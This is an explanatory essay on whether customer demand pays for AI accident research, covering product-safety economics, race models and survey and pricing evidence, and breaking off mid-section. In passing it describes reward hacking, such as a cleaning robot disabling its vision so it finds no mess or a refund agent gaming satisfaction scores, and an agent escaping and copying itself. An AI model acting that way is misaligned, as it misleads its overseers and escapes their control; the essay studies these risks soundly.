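# Market demand for reliable AI products as a source of funding for accident research

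## What does it mean to say that the market will pay for safer AI?

Accident research is the technical work of making AI systems behave as intended, including under unusual conditions and as they grow more capable. Some researchers and developers argue that the market will pay for much of it. They say customers will not buy AI that invents facts, breaks on unusual inputs or acts unpredictably, so companies competing for those customers have to fund the research that prevents such failures. Critics reply that customers pay to avoid only the failures they notice and suffer from, and that they would neither notice nor suffer from some of the worst accidents. Governments and charities can spend their money elsewhere if the market argument holds, but if it holds only for some kinds of accident, they need to know which ones.

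Suppose a retailer is choosing between two customer-service agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as looking up orders, issuing refunds and closing complaints. The cheaper agent sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact. For example, it promises a shopper a 90-day refund when the shop has no such rule. If it does this in one conversation in 500, the retailer handles 100,000 conversations a month, and honouring each invented promise costs $40, the retailer loses about $8,000 a month. It should be willing to pay up to that much more each month for an agent that never makes this mistake. The vendor of the better agent earns the premium and has a reason to spend part of it on keeping its agent more reliable.

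The incentive disappears if the agent instead invents a rule that denies shoppers a refund they are owed, because the retailer then saves money until somebody complains.

The retailer also pays for the model only indirectly. It pays a deployer (the company that built the agent into a product), which pays a provider (the company that trained the underlying model). Finding out why models invent rules is mostly the provider's job, but the provider may never hear from the retailer.

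### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

An accident here means harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguished accidents from misuse, in which people use AI for unethical and often malicious ends such as automated phishing. They argued that these two categories leave out structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes people's incentives, or from how existing incentives shape the technology. Structural harm can occur even when every system works as designed and nobody abuses one. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables required quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation and, on one contested reading, helped cause a war that few governments wanted.

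An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident, since nobody intended it, but market pressure helped cause it. This complicates the expectation that such pressure will prevent accidents.

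For the question of market demand, "accident" is better defined to include harm that someone is to blame for, since customers might punish negligence. Some writers would reserve the word for harm without blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing.

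Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave accident research its founding agenda. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each case with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
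- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. The robot has to work out from little feedback that it may throw away a stray sweet wrapper and must keep a stray phone (scalable oversight).
- The objective is right and the learning goes wrong. The robot experiments with a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or takes habits from the office onto a factory floor (distributional shift).

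A refund agent that learns from customer-satisfaction scores could discover that generous promises score well, which would be reward hacking at the retailer's expense. Amodei and colleagues expected that the better the field understood such problems, the more useful its systems would be. But they also described side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction and are therefore missing from the price, as when a robot breaks a vase that belongs to someone other than its buyer.

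### The claim and its authors' own exceptions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the strongest general statement of the claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and that market forces will drive the change because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They think the market will provide enough incentive in many cases, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps.

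They reason that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential work, so they drop unreliable systems early. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a bigger task. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably, and call it a major barrier to useful products. One of their examples is customer service, where errors are far less serious than in driving, but still serious enough that companies cannot simply let agents learn on real customers.

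Narayanan and Kapoor name several cases in which the market might fail to reward safety. Competition can become an arms race in which careless firms drive out careful ones. This happened in meatpacking, mining and steamboats because companies could push the consequences of poor safety onto others and consumers could not easily judge how safe the companies were. On their account, regulation ended those races. A deployer might also be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy comes too late to matter, as with an agent that controlled almost every consumer device and caused a catastrophic loss of data. Or an obscure company's agent might escape and copy itself. They leave military AI out of the analysis. They also concede that market forces arguably failed in social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause, whereas a self-driving car that crashes damages its maker's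 reputation at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate accidents from misalignment, in which a system works as its designers built it or its user commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what they wanted. Amodei and colleagues use an older and wider definition of accidents, in which a badly specified objective is a leading cause. The sentence about market forces therefore covers less than it would under that definition. Against misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity, and on the same gradual adoption. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

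### Why AI may differ from older industries

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the economics of product safety. If a company and its customers know how safe its product is, and the customers prefer safer products and act on that preference, an unsafe product will sell less or at a lower price and damage the company's reputation. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, the company should invest the socially optimal amount in safety. Real markets fall short of those conditions, so the incentive to invest comes from customers, liability law and regulation.

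Drug companies gain from being early to market, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the three sources together have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They give reasons to think each source is weaker for AI.

Customers cannot inspect a complex model to see whether it is safe, just as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. Buyers can wait and count failures after release, but this is a poor strategy when a failure may be irreversible. The developer may not know how safe its model is either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety while sincerely believing it spends enough.

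Liability law works badly when harm spreads thinly over many people, or when damages exceed what the company or its insurer can pay. The victims may not be the customers. For example, a mistaken pre-trial risk score hurts the person accused of a crime, but the court system buys the software.

Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that they often lack, and AI companies can move to another country. This part of the argument is the most dated. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found little law aimed at AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone. Dozens of them passed, though the number of bills is weak evidence of how much they improve safety.

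The two accounts are closer than they look, since both treat regulation as the remedy where markets fall short. They differ on how large the shortfall is, and Askell and colleagues deliberately chose a pessimistic case. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe real companies are like that.

### Which research industry would fund

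Andrew Critch, an AI researcher concerned with risks of human extinction, expected the market to pay for some areas of safety research but not others. In a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would neglect robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour on inputs that are unusual or designed to cause failure. He also expected money for getting one system to do what one person or institution wants, "because it's so profitable". No companies he saw were advertising yet for specialists in transparency, which is engineers' ability to see how their systems work, but he thought these specialists would be in high demand within ten years. He thought the market would neglect work that was "both hard and not profitable", above all getting many systems from many organisations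 to cooperate. He compared this problem to air pollution, where each polluter gains a little and no one in particular is at fault.

In a longer post of the same year, Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored the neglect of ten fields out of 10, with a forecast for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. Six of them show the pattern:

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
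|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning users' preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training many agents together | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Minimising side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Whether the market funds a line of research depends on whether the people paying benefit from it, not on how many machines it involves. As the row on training many agents together shows, Critch expected companies to want fleets of interacting machines and to pay for research that makes fleets work. He expected research on side effects to stay underfunded because its benefits go to people who are not paying.

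Critch also did not think that commercial money for robustness makes the world much safer. He assumed that companies release a system once its reliability reaches some level X, so better research brings the release date forward but leaves the product about as reliable. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed instead that a company releases a system when its reliability plus speed reaches a threshold, R + S ≥ Y. If Y is 10, a research advance might lead a firm to release at R = 8 and S = 2 instead of R = 6 and S = 4, giving the public a slower but more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

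Neither Critch nor Christiano offered data. The retailer might refuse any agent above a fixed error rate, which would fit Critch's rule, or it might pay a little more for each invented promise that an agent avoids, which would be closer to Christiano's.

### Five conditions

For demand to fund accident research, five things have to hold together, each of which can hold in part:

1. Buyers lose from failures. The retailer pays for the promises it has to honour.
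2. Buyers can detect the failures. The retailer can read transcripts and count invented rules.
3. Buyers move their money. A retailer that has wired an agent into its order system may find that switching costs more than the errors do.
4. Developers answer with research. A vendor could instead hard-code the refund policy or pass doubtful cases to staff, which might satisfy the customer without anyone learning why the model invents rules.
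5. The research also prevents accidents that buyers do not see. Whatever cures the invented refund rules has to make the model safer in jobs where nobody is counting.

The condition that buyers lose from an accident may not hold when the system harms a third party, someone who neither bought nor used it. If the retailer's agent gives a caller the home address of a person who once received a gift from the shop, that person bears the harm. The retailer loses only if a court or regulator penalizes it or bad publicity hurts its business.

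Rare, severe failures, or tail risks, are hard to detect. For example, a retailer's agent might refund every order in the database once in ten million conversations. A trial of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and at the retailer's volume the failure would occur on average once every eight years.

Buyers also cannot test today's version of a system for faults that will appear only after release or only in more capable systems. Research on the faults buyers do see may not carry over to these later ones. For example, a fix that stops a retailer's model from inventing refund rules may not work on a later model that runs the retailer's purchasing unsupervised. The gradual process of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends on both detection and research that carries over, because a bad system drops out early only if its faults already show in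 small jobs.

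## How could competition turn sales into safety research, and when does it do the reverse?

In *The Economics of Product Safety* (1973), the economist Walter Oi gave an early formal account of how informed buyers make safety profitable. Suppose a vendor spends x on care, the probability of a failure is then p(x), and a failure would cost the buyer h. A buyer who knows these figures will pay the value of a perfect product minus the expected loss p(x)h. The vendor gives up p(x)h in price and x in spending, so its profit is highest when x + p(x)h is smallest. If failures harm only the buyer, that sum is also the total cost to society of failures and their prevention, so the most profitable level of care is also the best for society.

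Suppose a refund agent that never invented a rule would be worth $20,000 a month to the retailer, and each invented promise costs the retailer $40. Care has diminishing returns in this illustration:

| Vendor's monthly spending on care | Invented promises a month | Retailer's loss | Price the retailer will pay | What the vendor keeps after paying for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 200 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
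| $500 | 100 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $15,500 |
| $1,500 | 50 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $16,500 |
| $3,500 | 25 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $15,500 |

The vendor spends $1,500 and leaves 50 false promises a month, because removing the next 25 would cost $2,000 and raise the price by only $1,000. So even fully informed buyers do not pay enough for the vendor to eliminate every failure.

Research pays when it makes care cheaper. If a discovery made each dollar of care twice as effective, the vendor's best spending on care would fall to about $1,160 a month and the retailer's loss to about $1,410. The two would save about $920 a month combined. A vendor with 1,000 such customers could spend up to $920,000 a month on the research, provided rivals did not copy the discovery and force the vendor to pass the saving on in lower prices.

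The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market pressure and regulation often do enough to make widely sold products safe that lawsuits add little safety for what they cost. Market pressure works only if buyers learn how dangerous a product is. If the retailer assumes that every agent invents a rule once in 500 conversations, it will pay $12,000 however much the vendor spends on care, so the vendor earns most by spending nothing.

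### When buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot judge quality. Buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from bad, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of the best cars refuse to sell at that price, average quality drops, the price drops with it, and more owners withdraw. In one version of Akerlof's model, no cars are sold even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner.

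Akerlof's sellers own cars of a given quality, whereas an AI vendor chooses how good its product will be. Suppose the refund agent costs $11,000 a month to run, and a careful vendor spends another $1,500 a month on care. The agent is worth $18,000 a month to the retailer if the vendor is careful and $12,000 if it is careless. The retailer cannot tell vendors apart and thinks half of them are careful, so it offers the average, $15,000. At that price a careful vendor makes $2,500 a month and a careless one makes $4,000, so careful vendors stop spending on care. Once the retailer expects this, it offers only $12,000, and a careful vendor would lose $500 a month at that price. The resulting deal creates $1,000 of value a month, whereas a deal with a careful vendor would create $5,500.

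Akerlof named several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees and brand names. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) shows when a brand name is enough. The vendor has to earn a premium over its costs, and customers have to leave once they discover that it has cut quality. If the premium is π a month, the monthly discount rate is r and the one-time saving from cutting quality is S, the vendor keeps quality up when π/r > S.

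Suppose the vendor earns a premium of $500 a month from the retailer and could save $18,000 once by skipping the tests on a new version. The retailer would notice the errors within weeks and leave for good. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the lost premiums are worth $50,000, so the vendor runs the tests. But if there is also a 10% chance each month that a rival with a better model will win the account anyway, the future premiums are worth only about $4,100, and the vendor skips the tests. Slow detection weakens the incentive too. If the account is secure but the retailer would take nine years to notice the errors, the lost premiums are worth about $17,000 today, still less than the saving.

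Fast technical progress can weaken the incentive to protect a reputation even when buyers are alert, because a vendor that expects to lose its customers to the next model gains little by keeping their trust. Fierce price competition can do the same, since a vendor with no margin loses nothing when a customer leaves. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete away their profits by spending on things such as advertising and shop signs, which become worthless if customers desert the brand, rather than by cutting prices. In Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), new firms sell good products below cost until buyers learn of their quality, and the premium they charge later repays the loss. On either account, a reliable AI vendor needs money up front and enough time to earn it back.

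Askell and colleagues note that the effects of reputation may be less simple than this. They cite a study of car recalls by Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild, which found that carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty for a recall. That fits Klein and Leffler's argument that firms with the largest premiums have the most to lose, but it also means that a little-known vendor may face a smaller penalty for a similar failure.

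### One provider and many competing deployers

The models so far have one seller and one buyer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one provider licenses a language model to several deployers that compete for the same customers. Tsoy's example is a group of rival travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies decide in this order:

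1. The provider chooses how much safety data, n, to collect and train on.
2. The provider bargains with each deployer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety data, k, to add for its own product.
4. Each deployer chooses how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

A deployer's cost of using the model, per unit sold, is a + b/(effective safety data)^β. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets how expensive the remaining accidents are, and β sets how quickly accident costs fall as data grows. If β is ½, a deployer has to quadruple its data to halve its accident costs. Tsoy took this form from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

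If a travel agency has k safety examples of its own and the provider has n, the agency's effective safety data is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the agency less well than its own. If ρ is ½, the provider's 10,000 examples help the agency only as much as 100 of its own. But unlike an agency's own examples, the provider's help all the agencies.

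In the basic model, only deployers face penalties and reputational damage from accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model.

Each deployer has a target for effective data. If the provider's data falls short, the deployer adds enough to reach the target, and otherwise it adds nothing. The target is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of one example and A measures how much the deployer's profit falls when its costs rise.

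Competition makes A larger than it would be if deployers maximised their joint profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts these sales as a gain, although they only move from one firm to another. Tsoy therefore finds that deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With three deployers, products that are moderate substitutes (γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = ½, the target is about 41% above the industry's optimum under Tsoy's formulas.

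This extra spending is not necessarily wasteful. In the same example, the target is still about 11% below the level that would maximise the sum of profits and customers' gains from trade. With ten deployers, it is about 4% above that level. Neither comparison includes the direct harm accidents do to customers.

But more competition does not always increase safety. With more deployers, each one sells less, so it gains less from saving a cent per sale. In this example, going from two deployers to ten cuts each deployer's target by about 42%. The target still moves further above the industry's optimum, because that optimum falls faster. The decline stops once there are so many deployers that the provider finds it worthwhile to collect all the data itself.

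Tsoy assumes that the provider and each deployer split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking all other deals as given. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only half of what that work is worth to deployers. With ρ = ½, it then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain separately, so nobody makes that offer. The provider invests even less if it charges per token, the unit of text by which providers usually charge.

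As long as deployers still add their own data, they make up for the provider's shortfall, so their products are no less safe. This is wasteful, because every travel agency pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The shortfall affects safety only when deployers have stopped adding data. Even then, strong competition can make deployers value safety so highly that the higher fees eliminate the shortfall, which is why Tsoy claims only that the provider *may* underinvest.

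In an informal extension of this model, Tsoy lets a deployer threaten to switch to another provider. The threat lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, as long as switching is hard enough that providers still earn something. Moving existing liability from deployers to the provider also changes only the fee, because the provider charges deployers for the risk it takes on.

Tsoy limits the model to "lower-impact errors" and leaves out catastrophic risks because, in the cost formula, accidents are frequent enough that their total cost grows in proportion to use and falls smoothly as training data grows. Tsoy also assumes that no deployer can use the language model to drive the others out of business. The predictions are not tested against data from real companies.

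Safety investment here also means collecting examples and training on them, which is only one kind of accident research.

### Races for a single prize

Models of AI races start from the possibility, which Tsoy excludes, that one developer's success could leave the others with little. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

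Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety makes disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or full safety if the formula gives a value above 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

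More rivals usually make this race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. With μ = 4 and e = ½, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

When all teams in this race can see each other's capabilities, the risk with two teams and μ = e = 1 rises from 50% to 67%, because rivals know how close they are to each other. The informed-buyer model, by contrast, depends on customers knowing how often a product fails. Openness about progress could therefore increase risk even if openness about failure rates reduces it.

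This model has no customers, so a careless team cannot lose sales. It is unclear whether AI development resembles a race for one prize. Askell and colleagues suggest that being first might help because the leader can keep its discoveries secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But they also note that followers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules. Some studies find that the advantages of following are often greater than those of being first.

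They also regard a definite finish line as speculative. Companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They would still have an incentive to hurry, especially when rivals are close, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed. Companies in an endless race would also always have future customers to lose, so the reputation mechanism can still work.

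Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. They assume that being first is very valuable. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

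When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always speed up development, but they reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical level and increase the risk when it is above.

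By the same reasoning, firms have a motive to ask for regulation, because a rule that slows everyone down hurts a firm less than slowing down alone. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons why companies race. One is the contest for commercial leadership. The other is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan measures both by how much a month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk of catastrophe added up over time) before a lab accepts it. If one rule binds three labs together, they accept a delay that removes 0.25% of hazard. A racing lab demands 8.3%:

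- 0.25% because it values earlier profits more than later ones;
- 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds;
- 7.5% because delay would lower its chance of winning the prize.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Part of the increase depends on how the model counts danger. If each added lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs can respond to more competition by slowing down, though total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

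Gan's results also bear on the disagreement between Critch and Christiano about whether better safety research makes products safer or only brings their release forward. When safety research becomes 25% more productive in Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the reduction remains, which is closer to Christiano's view than to Critch's. But Gan assumes the pressures that produce this result and has no evidence on how real companies behave.

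In this model, labs use some of their computing power to serve customers, but the revenue is not part of what they try to maximise. Gan left revenue out to isolate the incentive to develop faster. The model therefore cannot show how far pressure from customers would offset the race, and its results are not evidence that this pressure is weak.

### Shared danger can also slow companies down

Companies do not always race when a catastrophe would hit all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of it, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

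Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond only to their current positions. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back. When the risk is high, holding back is still an equilibrium, but both firms racing regardless is not. Companies that care only about profit then slow down without regulation, because each would rather keep its current profits than risk them to get ahead.

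Suppose two competing firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as racing firms do. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge then reduces their growth by two percentage points a year. Slowing down is better for both firms if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 2% a year. But each firm must also be confident that the other will not use the pause to pull ahead, so restraint requires a higher risk than this comparison suggests. Restraint is even harder when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

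*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result, that firms race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. The results differ because of the prize and what each firm expects its rival to do. In this model, the winner takes everything, and both firms suffer the same catastrophe whoever causes it. A firm that expects its rival to go ahead faces the catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger and keeps earning profits while it waits.

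### Why the models disagree about competition

The models that favour competition assume that a company makes many sales, and that the customer bears the losses from failures and eventually notices them. A company that saves money on care then loses later revenue, and more competition gives its customers more alternatives. The race models replace those future sales with a prize for the winner. In the reputation condition π/r > S, this is like adding a large benefit from speed to the saving S and making the future premium π depend on who wins, so a company that expects to lose everything if it comes second has no steady stream of premiums to protect.

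The kind of failure also matters, apart from the prize. A vendor can charge the retailer for preventing invented refund rules, but preventing a shared catastrophe benefits every company and many people who are not customers, and the vendor cannot charge them all. It still has some reason to prevent the catastrophe, since it would lose its own business too, but the labs in Gan's model count only a third of the danger they create.

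AI companies sell products to many customers while competing for the lead, so neither set of assumptions fully describes them. Suppose a lab can delay a release by a month to fix one of two faults. The first is that the model invents refund rules, which would cost the lab $30 million in sales over the model's life. The second would appear only when a later version runs a business unsupervised, so it costs no sales now, and the lab estimates its own expected loss from it at $5 million. If a month's delay would cost the lab $20 million by letting competitors gain ground, the lab delays to fix the first fault and releases the model with the second.

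A new competitor gives retailers another supplier to turn to, so the refund fault might now cost the lab $45 million in sales. It also makes the lab's lead easier to lose, so a month's delay might now cost $35 million. The lab still delays to fix the refund rules, but it has even less reason to delay for the hidden fault, because competition has raised the cost of delay without adding any sales to pay for that fix. If the race became so close that a month's delay cost $50 million, the lab would not delay for either fault. More competition can therefore improve or worsen the reliability that customers notice, depending on whether it raises the value of those customers faster than the cost of delay.

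## Do buyers of AI reward reliability?

Businesses say that errors worry them more than almost any other risk of AI. Their purchases are harder to interpret, because models that make fewer mistakes are usually also more capable, and a buyer pays one price for both. The case that buyers reward reliability is weakest for consumers, since experiments suggest that people often prefer a flattering or confident answer to a franker one.

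### What businesses say

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), lists inaccuracy among the risks that respondents' organisations were working to mitigate. But a company can do this by paying staff to check every answer while still buying from the same vendor, which may then feel no pressure to make its product more reliable. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited the use of AI, but the published findings give no equivalent figure for errors.

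McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents most often rated inaccuracy as a highly relevant risk (74%), followed by cybersecurity (72%). Nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents at full scale. That answer is closer to a refusal to buy than a relevance rating is, but it combines mistakes with hacking and other dangers. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so they probably take risks more seriously than their colleagues do. Even so, for almost every risk, fewer organisations were acting on it than called it relevant.

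It is unclear how often errors hurt these buyers. Only about 8% of the organisations in the trust survey reported an AI-related incident. According to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*, 51% of respondents to McKinsey's general 2025 survey reported at least one negative consequence of using AI, and 30% reported one from inaccuracy. The surveys' wording may explain much of the difference. A wrong figure that an employee catches before it reaches a client is a negative consequence, but few companies would record it as an incident.

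McKinsey sells advice about AI, and its surveys reach mostly companies that already use it. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the August survey reported regular use in at least one part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, found that 18% of American firms use AI in a business function. Larger firms use it more, so the share is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Companies that rejected AI because it makes mistakes are therefore mostly missing from McKinsey's results.

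Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, reached more of those companies by surveying nearly 750 financial executives, mainly through a panel run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks, which do not sell AI. More than 40% of the companies had not invested in AI in 2025. The most common reason was that the technology was too immature (42%), and another was that workers lacked the training to use it (36%). Executives who call AI immature may mean that it makes too many mistakes, but they may also mean that it lacks features they need or does not work with their software.

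Deloitte's *2Q 2026 CFO Signals Survey* (2026), however, cites a separate Deloitte poll of 1,326 finance leaders, in which the most common barrier to adopting AI was data security, at 47%. PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication, found that the share of chief financial officers citing errors and output problems with generative AI fell from 80% in July to 35% in December. Better models may explain part of that drop, but complaints about cost and maintenance fell even further, from 78.3% to 23.3%, so perhaps the companies had become better at using AI. The PYMNTS sample may also have been small, since all four percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 60.

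The results most favourable to the market argument come from vendors' surveys. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026) ranks accuracy first among the features buyers want, ahead of privacy, output quality and speed. AlphaSense sells AI research tools to such buyers, so it has an interest in that result.

### What businesses pay for

Companies are buying more AI despite concern about errors. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

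The best public data on which models buyers choose come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Developers there can switch models just by changing a name in their code. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), and its users probably switch more readily than a bank would.

In 2025 these users paid a large premium for closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of tokens, although they cost on average six times as much as open models, which anyone can download. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 87% cheaper even among models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models consistently handled less than 30% of tokens.

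*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) interprets the premium as payment for reliability, integration with other software, and avoiding the cost of switching. Demirer and colleagues more cautiously suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in capability, or that buyers may distrust open models because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or poorer customer support.

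Demirer and colleagues also studied what predicts the prices of 152 models. A model that scored one point higher on an index of eight benchmarks cost about 4% more. The index, together with a model's openness, ability to reason step by step, maximum text length, age and developer, explained roughly 61% of the variation in prices. None of these factors isolates reliability. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a retailer's cases and get the same benchmark score, but one always fails on the same kinds of case while the other fails at random. The retailer should pay more for the first model, because it can send the cases that model fails on to staff.

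The evidence on price sensitivity has a similar limitation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, which it attributes to loyalty to trusted models in important work. But expensive models also tend to be better, so quality may offset the effect of price even if buyers care a great deal about both.

Demirer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying companies that host the same model and change their prices from day to day. When a host cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by slightly more than 10%, so buyers respond to price when the products are nearly identical. The premium for closed models is therefore more likely to reflect something buyers value, but not necessarily fewer errors.

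### Do buyers move their money?

OpenRouter's users switch models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that demand for an improved model rose soon after its release and levelled off within a few weeks. According to Demirer and colleagues, the leading model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none existed ten months earlier.

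Fast turnover among models would support the market argument if buyers left because of errors, but they mostly follow new releases. It also weakens a company's incentive to protect its reputation, though less so if customers are loyal to the company rather than to a single model. There is some evidence of such loyalty in Anthropic's Sonnet series, where new versions mainly took usage from older Sonnets and had little effect on competitors. Most firms that use several models send over 90% of their usage to one, so a company that wins a customer's main workload has most of that customer's usage to lose.

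The premium for closed models did not hold back cheaper rivals for long. Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter show how quickly usage moved in 2026:

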